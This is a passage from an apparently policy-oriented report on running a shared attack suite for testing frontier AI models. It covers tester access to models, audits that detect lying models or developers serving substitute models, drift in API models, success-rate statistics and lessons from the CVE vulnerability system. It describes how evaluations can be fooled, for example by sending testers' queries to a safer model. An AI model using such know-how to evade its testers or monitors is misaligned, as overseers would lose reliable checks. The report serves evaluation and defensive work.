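In January 2026, companies were offering little access compared with these levels. It appears that no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed frontier model or had more than 20 business days for testing. The outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only one week, short of even the first level. A week is usually too little time to adapt the tests or repeat any that fail.

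Charnock and colleagues think companies could already provide the second level of access, because ordinary security measures would contain most of the risk. This seems right for fine-tuning on the developer's own computers. Sharing token probabilities needs more care, since researchers have used them to work out details of a model's size and design.

The study relies on public information, so it may have missed private arrangements. It includes no experiment to show how many more flaws testers find at each level of access. It also predates the offers of employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI made in September. Those offers are hard to place on the scale, because what an employee can see depends on the job.

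### Three simulated audits

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, published in November, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measure how valuable access is compared with other resources. They trained small programs to act as auditors and varied how much of a model each program could see, how many queries it could make and how large the program was. They did this for three kinds of audit.

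The first audit estimated how differently a model treats two groups of people. The team built 1,650 small models for it. Seeing more of a model's internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while making more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor program was large enough to use them. This makes sense because the audit was estimating a difference between two averages of the model's outputs.

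In the second audit, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The team measured how often the auditor program gave a dishonest response a higher suspicion score than an honest one, so a result of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The program stayed at about 0.5 when it had access to only the final answers, however many queries it made, but averaged roughly 0.7 when it had access to all the internal layers.

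The third audit looked for lies told by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. With no internal access, the auditor program scored 0.90 on average using 3,000 conversations. With access to the layer closest to the output, it scored 0.92 using only 100 conversations and 0.98 using all 3,000. Access to deeper layers added very little. These results were for the kind of lie the program had trained on. On new kinds of lies, a program with full access and the most data averaged only 0.67, and for one kind, more access made the result worse.

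None of these audits involved attacking a model, and the first two used models far smaller than a frontier model. The results also cover only these auditor programs, and better methods might need less access. But the first result probably applies to much of an attack suite's routine work, because an attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks is also an average of outputs. If 30 of 200 independent attempts succeed, the rate is 15%, with a standard error (a measure of the uncertainty from chance) of about 2.5 percentage points. With 2,000 attempts, the standard error falls to 0.8 points at the same rate, and seeing the weights would not reduce it. The paper doesn't test the separate task of finding new attacks.

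The second result suggests that final answers alone may not reveal whether a developer has supplied the right model. A company that wanted a better score could send the tester's queries to a safer version of its product. The tester therefore needs some access to the model's internals or another way to verify which model is running.

### Deep access without a copy of the weights

Handing over the weights is the riskiest way to provide deep access. In February 2023, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the model ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Once weights are public, nobody can recall them. But testers can run most of the same tests while the weights stay with the developer.

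One way is for testers to work in a secure room at the company, on its equipment, and leave without a copy of anything sensitive. Casper and colleagues compare this with nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. On-site testers can follow up on surprises quickly and ask staff for help. But travel is expensive, and a company that controls the room can watch what the testers do.

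Remote queries cost less. The developer hosts the model, runs testers' programs on the weights, such as a search for attacks, and returns only the results. Testers could first develop their programs on a mock version of the model. The developer has to check the results before returning them, because some that look harmless can help someone reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling disputes about testers' requests, so that a company couldn't use security as an excuse to refuse an awkward test.

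Secure enclaves, like the protected computing environment in Google's August pilot with OpenMined, hide the weights from the testers and the secret tests from the developer. Charnock and colleagues point out that enclaves have required everyone to be online at once, and such tools need to become more efficient before they can handle very large computations. Google's pilot used one of its smaller models, so it doesn't show whether enclaves are practical for a search that uses the internals of a frontier model.

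*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates how much each type of access contributes to security risks such as theft, tampering and accidental leaks. The report, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts.

Every type of access carries some risk. Permission to change a model's internals is the most dangerous, because an intruder could weaken its safeguards for every later user. Ordinary queries are among the least dangerous overall, but they rank high for jailbreak risk, and an attacker can collect many replies to train an imitation of the model. Stolen passwords make every other risk worse, as do accounts that still work after a test has ended. Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware security keys, access that expires automatically, logs of every session, and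 a check of the evaluator's security before it gets access.

These ratings are expert judgments, and Google supported the project. The report says some of the threats are hypothetical, and it does not cover government testers or open models. Still, most of its advice is ordinary cybersecurity practice, so a maintainer could adopt it without waiting for better evidence.

### The maintainer as a target for theft

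A shared maintainer could easily end up with access to every company's models, because it would need to check attacks on all the leading ones, perhaps before release and with their filters off. It would also hold a list of the attacks that work on each model. Hurel and colleagues do not discuss what would happen if one body had this much access.

Suppose six companies each use a separate tester, and each tester has a 2% chance of a serious breach in a year. If the breaches are independent, the chance that at least one company's model is exposed is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%, and the chance that all six are exposed is practically zero. If the companies instead share one tester with the same 2% risk, the chance of any breach falls to 2%, but a breach exposes all six models. The risk would probably also be higher than 2%, because hostile states would put more effort into breaching a tester with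 access to all six models. The shared tester could spend more on security than six small firms, but it is hard to know whether this would be enough.

The maintainer should never keep model weights, because someone who stole them would have the models permanently. Each developer should host its own model and give the maintainer access for testing. Someone who stole the maintainer's passwords could then misuse unfiltered models only until the companies cut off access. Access to each company's models should need separate credentials and should exist only while a test is running. The maintainer should keep the list of successful attacks on a different system from the one that connects to the models.

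Companies' fear that evaluators will carry secrets to a rival also applies to the maintainer's staff. The maintainer would reduce that risk by assigning different people to each company for the work that needs the deepest access. But Casper and colleagues suggest that company employees may be more likely to carry secrets to a rival, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

### How far open-weight models can stand in for closed ones

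Anyone can use white-box methods on an open-weight model without asking permission. A maintainer can use such models to train staff, check a harness or grader, and develop attacks to try on closed models. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from searches that used the weights of open models.

An attack developed this way exposes a real weakness in a closed model if it succeeds there. The tester learns much less from a failure, because the closed model may have a similar weakness that needs a slightly different attack. CAISI found that attacks that beat weaker models often fail on more resistant ones, so an open model is a poor substitute for a closed one with much stronger defences. The open model also lacks the separate filters that protect many commercial products.

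Goyal and colleagues found that the benefit of full access varies a good deal even among open models. With access only to the text, their auditor program scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma. Someone who used one of these models to decide how much access auditors need would get the wrong answer for the other.

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly 3 to 12 months on common benchmarks, so they are fairly good for developing attack methods. But tests on them cannot show whether a particular unreleased model is safe, especially if the testers are worried about its newest abilities.

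### What each candidate can see and demand

| Maintainer | Access so far | What it could compel |
|---|---|---|
| Academic or community group | Customer accounts for closed models, full access to open-weight ones | Nothing |
| Body the developers fund | None yet for the planned Standards Authority | Whatever members agree to, until they leave |
| Government institute | Some unreleased models, some with filters off | Very little, since testing in Britain and the US is voluntary |
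| Independent auditor | Employee-like access at Anthropic, narrower access at OpenAI | Whatever its contract says |
| Several bodies, as CFR proposes | Whatever each has negotiated | Access promised in multi-year agreements |

Government institutes have had the best access for testing safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and CAISI several versions of their filters, the filters' scores, and details of how the safeguards work and where they are weak. An attack suite's maintainer would find this more useful than general access to a company's offices. But the institutes cannot require companies to provide it, and AISI's access also depends on the US government, as the dispute in September showed.

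Auditors now have the broadest access to companies, though it varies widely. In October, Anthropic said that besides METR, it was working with the evaluator SecureBio and in early talks with Hugging Face. Even when auditors work on site, their access can still be limited. Goyal and colleagues describe how three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. The researchers could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

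The EU's voluntary code of practice comes closest to establishing a right of access. Companies that sign it agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, and it treats 20 business days as suitable for most tests. The code does not define "appropriate", so a company and an evaluator could reasonably disagree about whether it includes fine-tuning. Laws that require audits could settle this by setting a minimum level of access for each kind of test.

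A maintainer does not always need the deepest access to every model. For routine scores, it needs ordinary queries to a fixed snapshot and enough attempts to make the result precise. Before a major release, it should also be able to test with the filters off and see the reasoning traces. Evaluators could do white-box testing in short sessions on the developer's computers and send any new attacks to the maintainer. Every published score should state what access the testers had, because a low attack success rate means much less if they could only read the model's replies.

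## Whether results can be repeated when the model behind an API changes

A tester with good access to a model can run the same attacks a month later and get a different score. The model may have become harder to break, the company may have tightened a filter, or the tester may have updated the grader. API customers can't see most of what happens on the provider's computers. A maintainer that wants to compare scores over time therefore has to hold constant as much as it can and measure the rest.

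### What can change between two runs

The most obvious change is to the weights. A developer may train a model further to block a new jailbreak, and a company that hosts someone else's model may store its weights less precisely to save money. A model's standing instructions can also change while its weights stay the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents that year in which users of the social network X got a version of the chatbot Grok with altered instructions. The explanations given were rogue employees in two cases and a faulty update in the third.

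A company can also update its safety filters without changing the model's name, or route some requests to a different model, such as a smaller one at busy times.

Even when none of this changes, a model rarely gives identical replies. It gives each possible next token a score, and the server picks one at random. The odds depend on a setting called temperature:

chance of token i = e^(zᵢ/T) / (sum of e^(z/T) over all tokens)

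Here zᵢ is the token's score and T is the temperature. When T is near zero, the server almost always picks the token with the highest score. Testers often used a low temperature to make results steadier, but that option is disappearing. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists temperature and two related settings as removed from the October 2026 version of its API, and Google deprecated the same three in July. Testers of the newest models may have to accept more randomness and make more attempts.

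A low temperature never removed all the variation between replies. Servers process several customers' requests together, and the number of requests in the group slightly affects rounding in the calculations. Successive requests may also run on different chips. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, rounding can determine which one the server picks, and the rest of the reply may then differ.

Testers' own tools also change. In September 2026, Google replaced its Antigravity agent with a version that had different built-in tools for reading and editing files, and scheduled the old one to shut down 18 days later. Testers who ran those tools on their own computers had to rewrite part of their harness. OpenAI set a shutdown date of 30 November for its hosted evaluation service, including the graders, so anyone who relied on it needs new software.

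A dated snapshot fixes only some of this:

| What can change | Does a snapshot fix it? | What else a tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, if the provider keeps its promise | Check whether the model's replies have changed |
| Standing instructions | No | Write and save them, where the provider allows it |
| Safety filters | No | Ask for the filter's version, or test with filters off |
| Routing between models | Not reliably | Ask the provider which model answered |
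| Sampling settings | No | Record them and make more attempts |
| Numerical noise | No | Repeat the test on an unchanged version |
| Harness and tools | No | Save the exact version |
| Grader | Only if the grader is itself a fixed model | Mark old replies again with the new grader |

A server fault can also change a model's behaviour while its name stays the same. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, cite faults at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's replies worse. The faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went unnoticed for weeks.

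### Drift from one version to the next

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early study of drift, compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number was prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4 also became less willing to answer sensitive questions, a change that an attack suite would detect.

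The prime-number result partly reflects how the researchers built the test. Half of the 1,000 numbers were prime, and the June version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them composite, so it scored about 50%. On a test with only composite numbers, it would have scored nearly 100%. The June version had also mostly stopped following the instruction to reason step by step. An attack that depends on a model following a particular instruction could fail for the same reason, even if the model's safeguards had not improved.

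Those models are long out of date, and OpenAI had given the two snapshots different dates, so nobody was misled about which was which. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a case that would be easier to miss. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test. The provider can point that name at an updated model, so this was not a broken promise. But a tester who recorded only the name would have had two contradictory results for what looked like one model.

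### Testing whether an API serves the stated model

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way for customers to check whether an API serves the model its provider advertises. The tester needs a trusted copy of the model, such as one running on weights downloaded from the developer. The test works as follows:

1. The tester chooses some prompts. In the main experiments, these were 25 short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages, which the model had to continue.
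2. The tester collects about ten replies to each prompt from the trusted copy and ten from the API.
3. Software compares pairs of replies to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same character.
4. It averages the counts for pairs from the trusted copy, pairs from the API, and mixed pairs with one reply from each.
5. It combines the averages into a distance between the two sources.
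6. It recalculates the distance many times using only replies from the trusted copy, to see how large it gets by chance. If the API's distance is larger than nearly all of these, the tester concludes that the API is serving something different.

The distance in step 5 is

similarity within the trusted copy + similarity within the API − 2 × similarity of mixed pairs

Suppose two replies from the trusted copy match in 30 positions on average, as do two from the API, but a pair with one reply from each matches in only 25. The distance is 30 + 30 − (2 × 25) = 10. If both sources served the same model, mixed pairs would match in about as many positions as the others, and the distance would be close to zero.

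In simulations, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting alterations such as less precise weights or a hidden watermark. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints (addresses where a company serves a particular model) that offered four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave different replies from Meta's published weights. The standard was fairly lenient, because an endpoint passed if it matched the model at either of two common levels of precision. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

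A failed test does not show what the provider changed or whether the model became less safe. The results are more than two years old. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the paper discloses his role. The team did not share the results with any provider before publication.

Checking an API against a trusted copy of its model costs less than $1 per audit, but outsiders have no such copy of a closed model. They can compare the API's replies with ones they saved earlier, which may reveal a change but cannot show that the earlier replies came from the right model. Only the developer, or a tester it allows to run the weights in a protected environment, can supply trusted replies for comparison.

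A dishonest provider could also recognise the test's prompts and use the genuine model only for those. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test whose queries are harder to recognise, but this test also needs an authentic copy of the model.

The risk is greater when testers buy access through an unofficial reseller, as some may do to save money or avoid having their accounts suspended. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test from Gao and colleagues to three such services. The models one service sold as GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 gave measurably different answers from the official models on maths and science questions. A shared suite should therefore accept results only when testers accessed the model directly from the developer or through a host that has passed an identity test.

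### Watching for silent changes

Chauvin and colleagues estimated in 2025 that hourly monitoring of one endpoint with the Gao test would cost about $146 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Their own method, which costs 14 cents, sends the single letter "x" and records the probabilities for the first token of the reply. These probabilities vary because of numerical noise, so the software compares their averages over time.

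The team watched 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. They asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, but none confirmed one. Nebius said it makes changes regularly but would not give details.

The team found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. At the average rate across all providers, 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, OpenAI would have had about six. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI kept those models stable, although the team counted only large shifts.

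Many APIs do not reveal token probabilities, so the 2026 method looks for inputs on which two tokens are tied for the highest score. Suppose a small update to the model raises one of the tied scores by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's chance of being chosen rises from 50% to about 50.2%, which would take a huge number of replies to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises from 50% to 99.995%, and a few replies are enough.

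Chauvin and colleagues used this method on 53 mostly inexpensive endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One of these matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion.

Neither method is enough for an attack suite. The letter "x" is unlikely to trigger a safety filter, so a company could rewrite its filters undetected. The 2026 method also works best at the lowest temperature, which customers can no longer choose on Anthropic's newest models. It fails when a provider hides the start of the model's reasoning. A maintainer could use these methods to detect changes to the model itself, but would also need to send some real attacks to detect changes to the safeguards.

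### How long old models stay available

To repeat an old result exactly, a tester needs the old model. The three largest closed-model developers retire models on different terms.

| Company | Notice | Recent example | Requests to a retired model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for generally available models, 3 for specialised ones, possibly 2 weeks for previews | GPT-5 lasts 16 months, to 11 December 2026 | Fail |
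| Anthropic | At least 60 days for public models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months, to 30 November 2026 | Fail |
| Google (Gemini API) | Two weeks for Gemini 4 Argon, four for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 4 Argon lasts nine weeks, to 15 December 2026 | Often go to a newer model |

OpenAI makes the longest general promise, six months' notice before it shuts down a model. The company can give less notice for safety or compliance reasons, and its list of shutdown dates shows only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

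Google's practice of redirecting requests to another model is the riskiest for testers because a test can keep running after the model it targets is gone. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements, records that Google has sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December. In September, Google had told customers that it would serve the 2.5 models "until further notice". From 15 December, it will send requests for Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, which may spend longer reasoning about difficult tasks. Google announces these switches, but if a test's maintainer misses the notice, a scheduled run would record the new model's score under the old model's name.

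An error message is much safer, because the tester finds out immediately that the model is unavailable. Google's business platform, Google Cloud, told customers in May 2026 that requests for retired models would usually fail. The same snapshot can therefore behave differently on two of Google's services, so a test record should name the service as well as the model.

Because of these retirements, outside testers can no longer repeat some important results. In October 2025, Anthropic retired the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that CAISI had hijacked 81% of the time, nine months after CAISI published that result. Of the six models that OpenAI and Anthropic compared in their joint exercise, Anthropic has retired both of its own, and OpenAI will shut down o3 on 11 December and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January.

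Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for comparative studies. It has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and it hopes to make past models available again eventually. This is valuable because nobody can recreate lost weights. But the promise doesn't give testers a right to use the archived models, and the weights alone would not reproduce a product that also had filters.

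A company can keep an old model running. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, and says it retires models because of the cost and complexity of public access. But The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that Opus 3 stayed available to paying users as a special case. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. Occasional access for a few testers should cost much less than keeping a model open to everyone.

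### How large a change has to be

Suppose an attack succeeds in 24 of 200 attempts on one version of a model and in 16 of 200 on the next. The success rate has fallen from 12% to 8%, which a company could advertise as a one-third improvement. To see whether chance could explain the drop, a tester compares it with the variation to expect if both versions were equally vulnerable. Together the two runs had 40 successes in 400 attempts, or 10%, so

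z = (0.12 − 0.08) / √(0.10 × 0.90 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 0.04 / 0.03 ≈ 1.33

This drop could easily be due to chance, which would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 18% of the time. Researchers usually look for a z-score of at least 1.96, which chance produces only 5% of the time.

It could also be real. If the true rates were 12% and 8%, a test with 200 attempts per version would detect the difference only about 27% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the number of attempts needed on each version is roughly

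(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.12 − 0.08)² ≈ 880

With one attempt at each request, neither HarmBench nor JailbreakBench is large enough to detect a change of this size reliably.

An attack that scores zero in testing may still work occasionally. If its true success rate is 1%, the chance that it fails 300 times in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A maintainer that sees no successes in 300 attempts should therefore report that the true rate could be as high as about 1%. An attacker who can automate thousands of attempts would find a 1% success rate very useful.

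### Why repeated tries are not independent

All these calculations assume that the attempts are independent. If a tester makes ten tries at each of 20 requests, the 200 attempts aren't independent, because tries at the same request tend to succeed or fail together. If the model refuses a request about bank fraud nine times, it will probably refuse it a tenth time.

Statisticians measure this tendency with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if tries at the same request are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. For m tries at each request, the effective number of independent attempts is

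total attempts / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If 200 attempts consist of ten tries at each of 20 requests, and the correlation between tries at the same request is 0.5, the effective sample size is 200 / 5.5, or about 36. A single request that used to work ten times out of ten and now works twice could account for the whole drop from 24 successes to 16.

Running the same 20 requests ten times each shows whether the model's behaviour on those requests has changed, but it gives much less information about the many other requests an attacker might make. A maintainer learns more about those by running 200 different requests once each, although it has to write and check them all.

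Comparing the two versions request by request also helps. Suppose a tester tries each of 200 requests once on each version, with the same totals of 24 successes on the old version and 16 on the new. In one case, eight requests stopped working and none started. If the versions were equally vulnerable, the chance that all eight changes would go the same way is 2 × 0.5⁸, or about 0.8%, so the improvement is probably real. In another case, 20 requests stopped working and 12 started. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 20% of the time. Readers cannot distinguish these cases if a published report gives only the totals.

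Even a very large z-score shows only that the score changed, and the cause may be the grader. Suppose the true success rate stays at 10%. A grader that catches 93% of real successes and wrongly counts 3% of failures as successes gives a score of 12%. If the maintainer replaces it with one that catches 71% of real successes and wrongly counts 1% of failures as successes, the score falls to 8% with no change in the model.

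### What a maintainer can do

The first remedy is pinned model versions, which developers have to provide. A testing body funded by developers could require its members to give every model a dated name, announce retirements at least six months ahead, and return an error message instead of automatically rerouting requests to another model. An independent auditor could put the same terms in its contract. An academic group lacks that bargaining power, so it can only record which version it used and finish testing before the developer retires it.

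Archived models would let testers rerun an old attack years later, for instance to check whether a success the developer disputed was real. The developer should host the archive, keep the filters, standing instructions and server software along with the weights, and let approved testers use the archived models for a set period. A law could give a government institute this right, and five years seems reasonable, based on the FRONTIER Act's rule for auditors' records. Without a law, Anthropic's promise to keep its weights is a good starting point for negotiation.

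Any maintainer, including an academic group, can use a control model. It would download an open-weight model, keep the files unchanged, and run the suite on it whenever it tests the closed models. If the control's score changes by more than chance would explain, the likely cause is the harness, the grader or the server, since the weights are the same. A new grader might misjudge only the style of one company's model, which the control would not reveal, so the maintainer should also keep a few hundred replies graded by people and run every new grader on them. JailbreakBench's team avoided part of this problem by choosing a grader with public weights.

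Full logs let testers investigate a change after it happens. The log should include every prompt and reply, the time, the settings, the service, and the versions of the model, harness and grader. A tester can then regrade old replies with a new grader or compare two runs request by request. Only the developer knows which filter and server handled a request, so a body funded by developers is best placed to agree on a common format for that information. The complete logs would contain working attacks, so an auditor or a government institute could keep them and publish a version with the attacks removed.

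Scheduled reruns show roughly when a change happened, and they suit a maintainer with steady funding, such as a government institute or a body the developers fund. The maintainer could monitor each model every hour with one of the cheap methods and run a larger test after an alarm. To catch changes in the filters, it could also send a small set of attacks and harmless requests on the same topics every week. Some of the attacks could be old ones that every developer already blocks, since a sudden success would mean a safeguard had failed.

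Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A maintainer that compared 20 models with their previous scores every month would make 240 comparisons a year, and at the usual 5% threshold about 12 would look like real changes by chance alone. The maintainer should repeat the test before announcing that a model has become less safe, and should occasionally run the suite twice on the same snapshot to measure how much scores vary when nothing has changed. The 2023 drift study included such a check. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that the same version gave a different answer when asked again 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in the other.

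## What the rules of vulnerability databases offer

A maintainer that finds a working attack has to tell the developers and give the flaw a name that everyone can use. The software industry has had a system for this since 1999. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public list that gives each known software flaw an identifier, such as CVE-2025-43714, so that a security company in Japan and a hospital in Spain know they mean the same one. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) put the list at 327,000 records in April.

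Hundreds of organisations, many of them competitors, add to the CVE list under one set of rules. The founders of an attack suite could borrow several of those rules, and could learn as much from how close CVE came to stopping in 2025.

### How CVE works

CVE's only sponsor is CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (a different body from CAISI, the AI testing centre). MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, runs the programme, and a board approves the rules. Most of the daily work falls to CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organisations allowed to assign identifiers and publish records. There were 502 of them at the end of March 2026, including software companies, open-source projects, research groups and national response teams.

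Each CNA has a scope, a public statement of which flaws it handles. An applicant drafts its own scope, which needs approval from MITRE and a supervising organisation called a Root. A software company's scope usually covers its own products, while a research group's covers flaws it discovers in products that no other CNA handles. The board can remove a CNA that seriously or repeatedly breaks the rules.

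Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the CNA with the most appropriate scope gets the first chance to assign an identifier. This is often the product's maker, so companies get the first say on whether their own products are flawed. But if a flaw is already public and the company refuses to assign an identifier, or doesn't reply within 72 hours, the Root decides whether the flaw is real. If it is, the Root has another 72 hours from learning of the refusal to get a different CNA to assign one. A company that stays silent can therefore delay a record by about six days but can't block it.

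Companies have more power over flaws that are still secret. If the company denies that the flaw exists, the finder must file a formal dispute. If it accepts the flaw but won't assign an identifier, the finder can ask a CNA of last resort, a role that MITRE fills. Under a rule in force since August 2026, a CNA also loses its right of first refusal if it requires people requesting an identifier to accept terms that interfere with publishing a record. This rule would stop an AI developer from using a secrecy clause in its bug bounty to keep flaws off the list.

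Anyone can dispute a CVE record. The two sides should first try to settle the dispute themselves, and a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) can mark the record as "disputed" and explain why. Other members of the CVE programme have to show the tag and the explanation whenever they display the record. The maintainer of an attack suite could easily adopt the same rule, publishing a score on time with the developer's objection beside it instead of holding the score back until they agreed.

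Under CVE's rules, two flaws get separate identifiers if a company could fix one without fixing the other. Ten products that contain the same faulty code share one identifier, but if ten companies each made the same mistake in their own code, each company's flaw gets its own. A CNA assigns one identifier if it can't tell whether two problems can be fixed separately, and two if it can't tell whether two products share code.

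The board has to consult members before it changes any of this, and it can't apply a change to existing records. A suite maintainer needs the same limits, because applying a new counting rule to old results would change every published score.

### Coordinated disclosure

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people who can fix it before telling the public. The finder and the company agree on a publication date, and the company prepares a fix in the meantime. Finders usually set a deadline, because without one a company could leave its customers exposed for years.

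A neutral coordinator can help when a flaw affects many companies. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, coordinates such cases and in 2020 built a platform called VINCE to handle reports. CISA used VINCE until 17 September 2026, when it moved to its own version, which it says better supports cases with several parties (Poireault (2026), in *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*).

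CVE requires each CNA to publish a disclosure policy but sets no disclosure deadline and leaves the policy's contents to the CNA. AI developers also set their own terms. Anthropic, for example, supports researchers' right to publish the flaws they find but asks them to wait for its written confirmation. If three companies had a term like this and none had a deadline, the slowest would decide when the public found out about a flaw they shared. The maintainer of a shared suite should therefore set one deadline for everyone and publish a rule for extending it.

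### How the US database fell behind

A CVE record can be very brief. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, adds details such as severity scores and lists of affected products, and many security tools rely on them. The NVD built up a large backlog in 2024. In April 2025 NIST put off work on entries from before 2018. A year later it stopped trying to add details to every entry and said it would concentrate on the most critical ones, according to CSO Online's *NIST cuts down CVE analysis amid vulnerability overload* (2026). NIST has since asked the public how AI could help, according to todb's *Simmering in the hot alphabet soup of vuln management* (2026).

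The main cause is volume. Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* that submissions to the NVD rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that in early 2026 they were a third higher than a year before. CVE had published more than 67,000 records for 2026 by 18 September, and one forecast puts the total at 96,000 by the end of the year. AI has increased the volume. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws published in June was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April.

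In *VDB Woes*, a series about running vulnerability databases, Jericho (2026) names two main difficulties. The first is the time analysis takes, which depends on the size of the team. The second is that the work never ends and keeps growing. Maintainers of an attack suite would face both, since software can already write attacks in bulk.

The CVE Program is trying to make its largest new contributors do more of the checking. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial for frontier AI companies that want to assign identifiers to flaws their models find in other people's software. The companies must provide reproducible evidence, have a person validate each finding, and look for duplicates. A suite maintainer could ask the same of companies that submit attacks. It would need to be more lenient with students and volunteers, who may have a good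 attack but no money to test it thoroughly.

### The April 2025 scare

On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that its government funding for CVE would run out the next day. The website would have stayed up, but MITRE would have added no new records after 16 April, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). A MITRE executive expected a lapse to worsen national databases, security tools and emergency response. CISA extended the contract late that night, as Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reports.

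Matt Hartman, a senior CISA official, later said that the problem was contract administration, not funding. That may well be true, but it isn't very reassuring, because a late signature could have stopped new records just as a budget cut could.

By then hundreds of CNAs were assigning identifiers, but they all still depended on one central list with one operator and one sponsor. CVE's experience therefore weakens one argument for dividing an attack suite among several bodies, because having many contributors doesn't protect the suite if they all rely on a single server or funder.

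### Who pays for CVE and who controls it

After the scare, some of CVE's board members announced a nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, that could take over the programme (Security Boulevard's *CISA Lays Out Roadmap for CVE Program’s ‘Quality Era’* (2025)). They argued that a resource the whole world uses should not depend on a single government. *The good news is CISA will probably keep paying*, a commentary on Energy Central, values MITRE's contract at $40 million and claims that the foundation has lined up more than enough money to replace it, but this is one writer's account.

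CISA replied that private organisations have conflicts of interest and put "shareholder value over national security". A nonprofit has no shareholders, so this describes the CVE Foundation poorly. But CISA is right to worry that the companies that funded the foundation might also sell products with flaws on the list. An attack suite that AI developers paid for would have the same problem.

CISA has kept the programme, and its funding looks safer than before. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that CISA and MITRE have renegotiated their contract to remove the expiry date that caused the panic. Unnamed sources said the money now seems to come from a protected line in CISA's budget. In January, the board heard that there would be "no funding cliff in March", when the emergency extension was due to end.

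The US government has always been CVE's only funder, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads*, which recommends that other countries help pay for a global catalogue with more open governance. That has not happened, but Europe has gained some control. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is now a Root. In nine months, it brought 20 organisations under its supervision, eight of which it took over from MITRE (Bada 2026, *Comment l'ENISA est devenue un pivot du programme CVE en neuf mois*). The newest include NATO's communications agency and a company that specialises in AI.

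The EU also has a vulnerability database, but it builds on CVE identifiers and so would work less well if CVE stopped. GCVE, a scheme that Luxembourg's computer incident response centre launched in 2025, is more independent because member organisations can create identifiers without getting them from a central authority. This removes the single point of failure but makes it easier for two organisations to give the same flaw different identifiers.

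In September 2026, CISA published a plan to improve the quality of CVE records. Mascellino lists metrics it suggests, such as how quickly the programme resolves conflicts of interest and how often it corrects a record after publication. The plan sets no targets or deadlines. Even so, a suite maintainer could usefully publish similar figures about itself from the start, since outsiders will see little of its other work.

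### Reporting flaws in AI models

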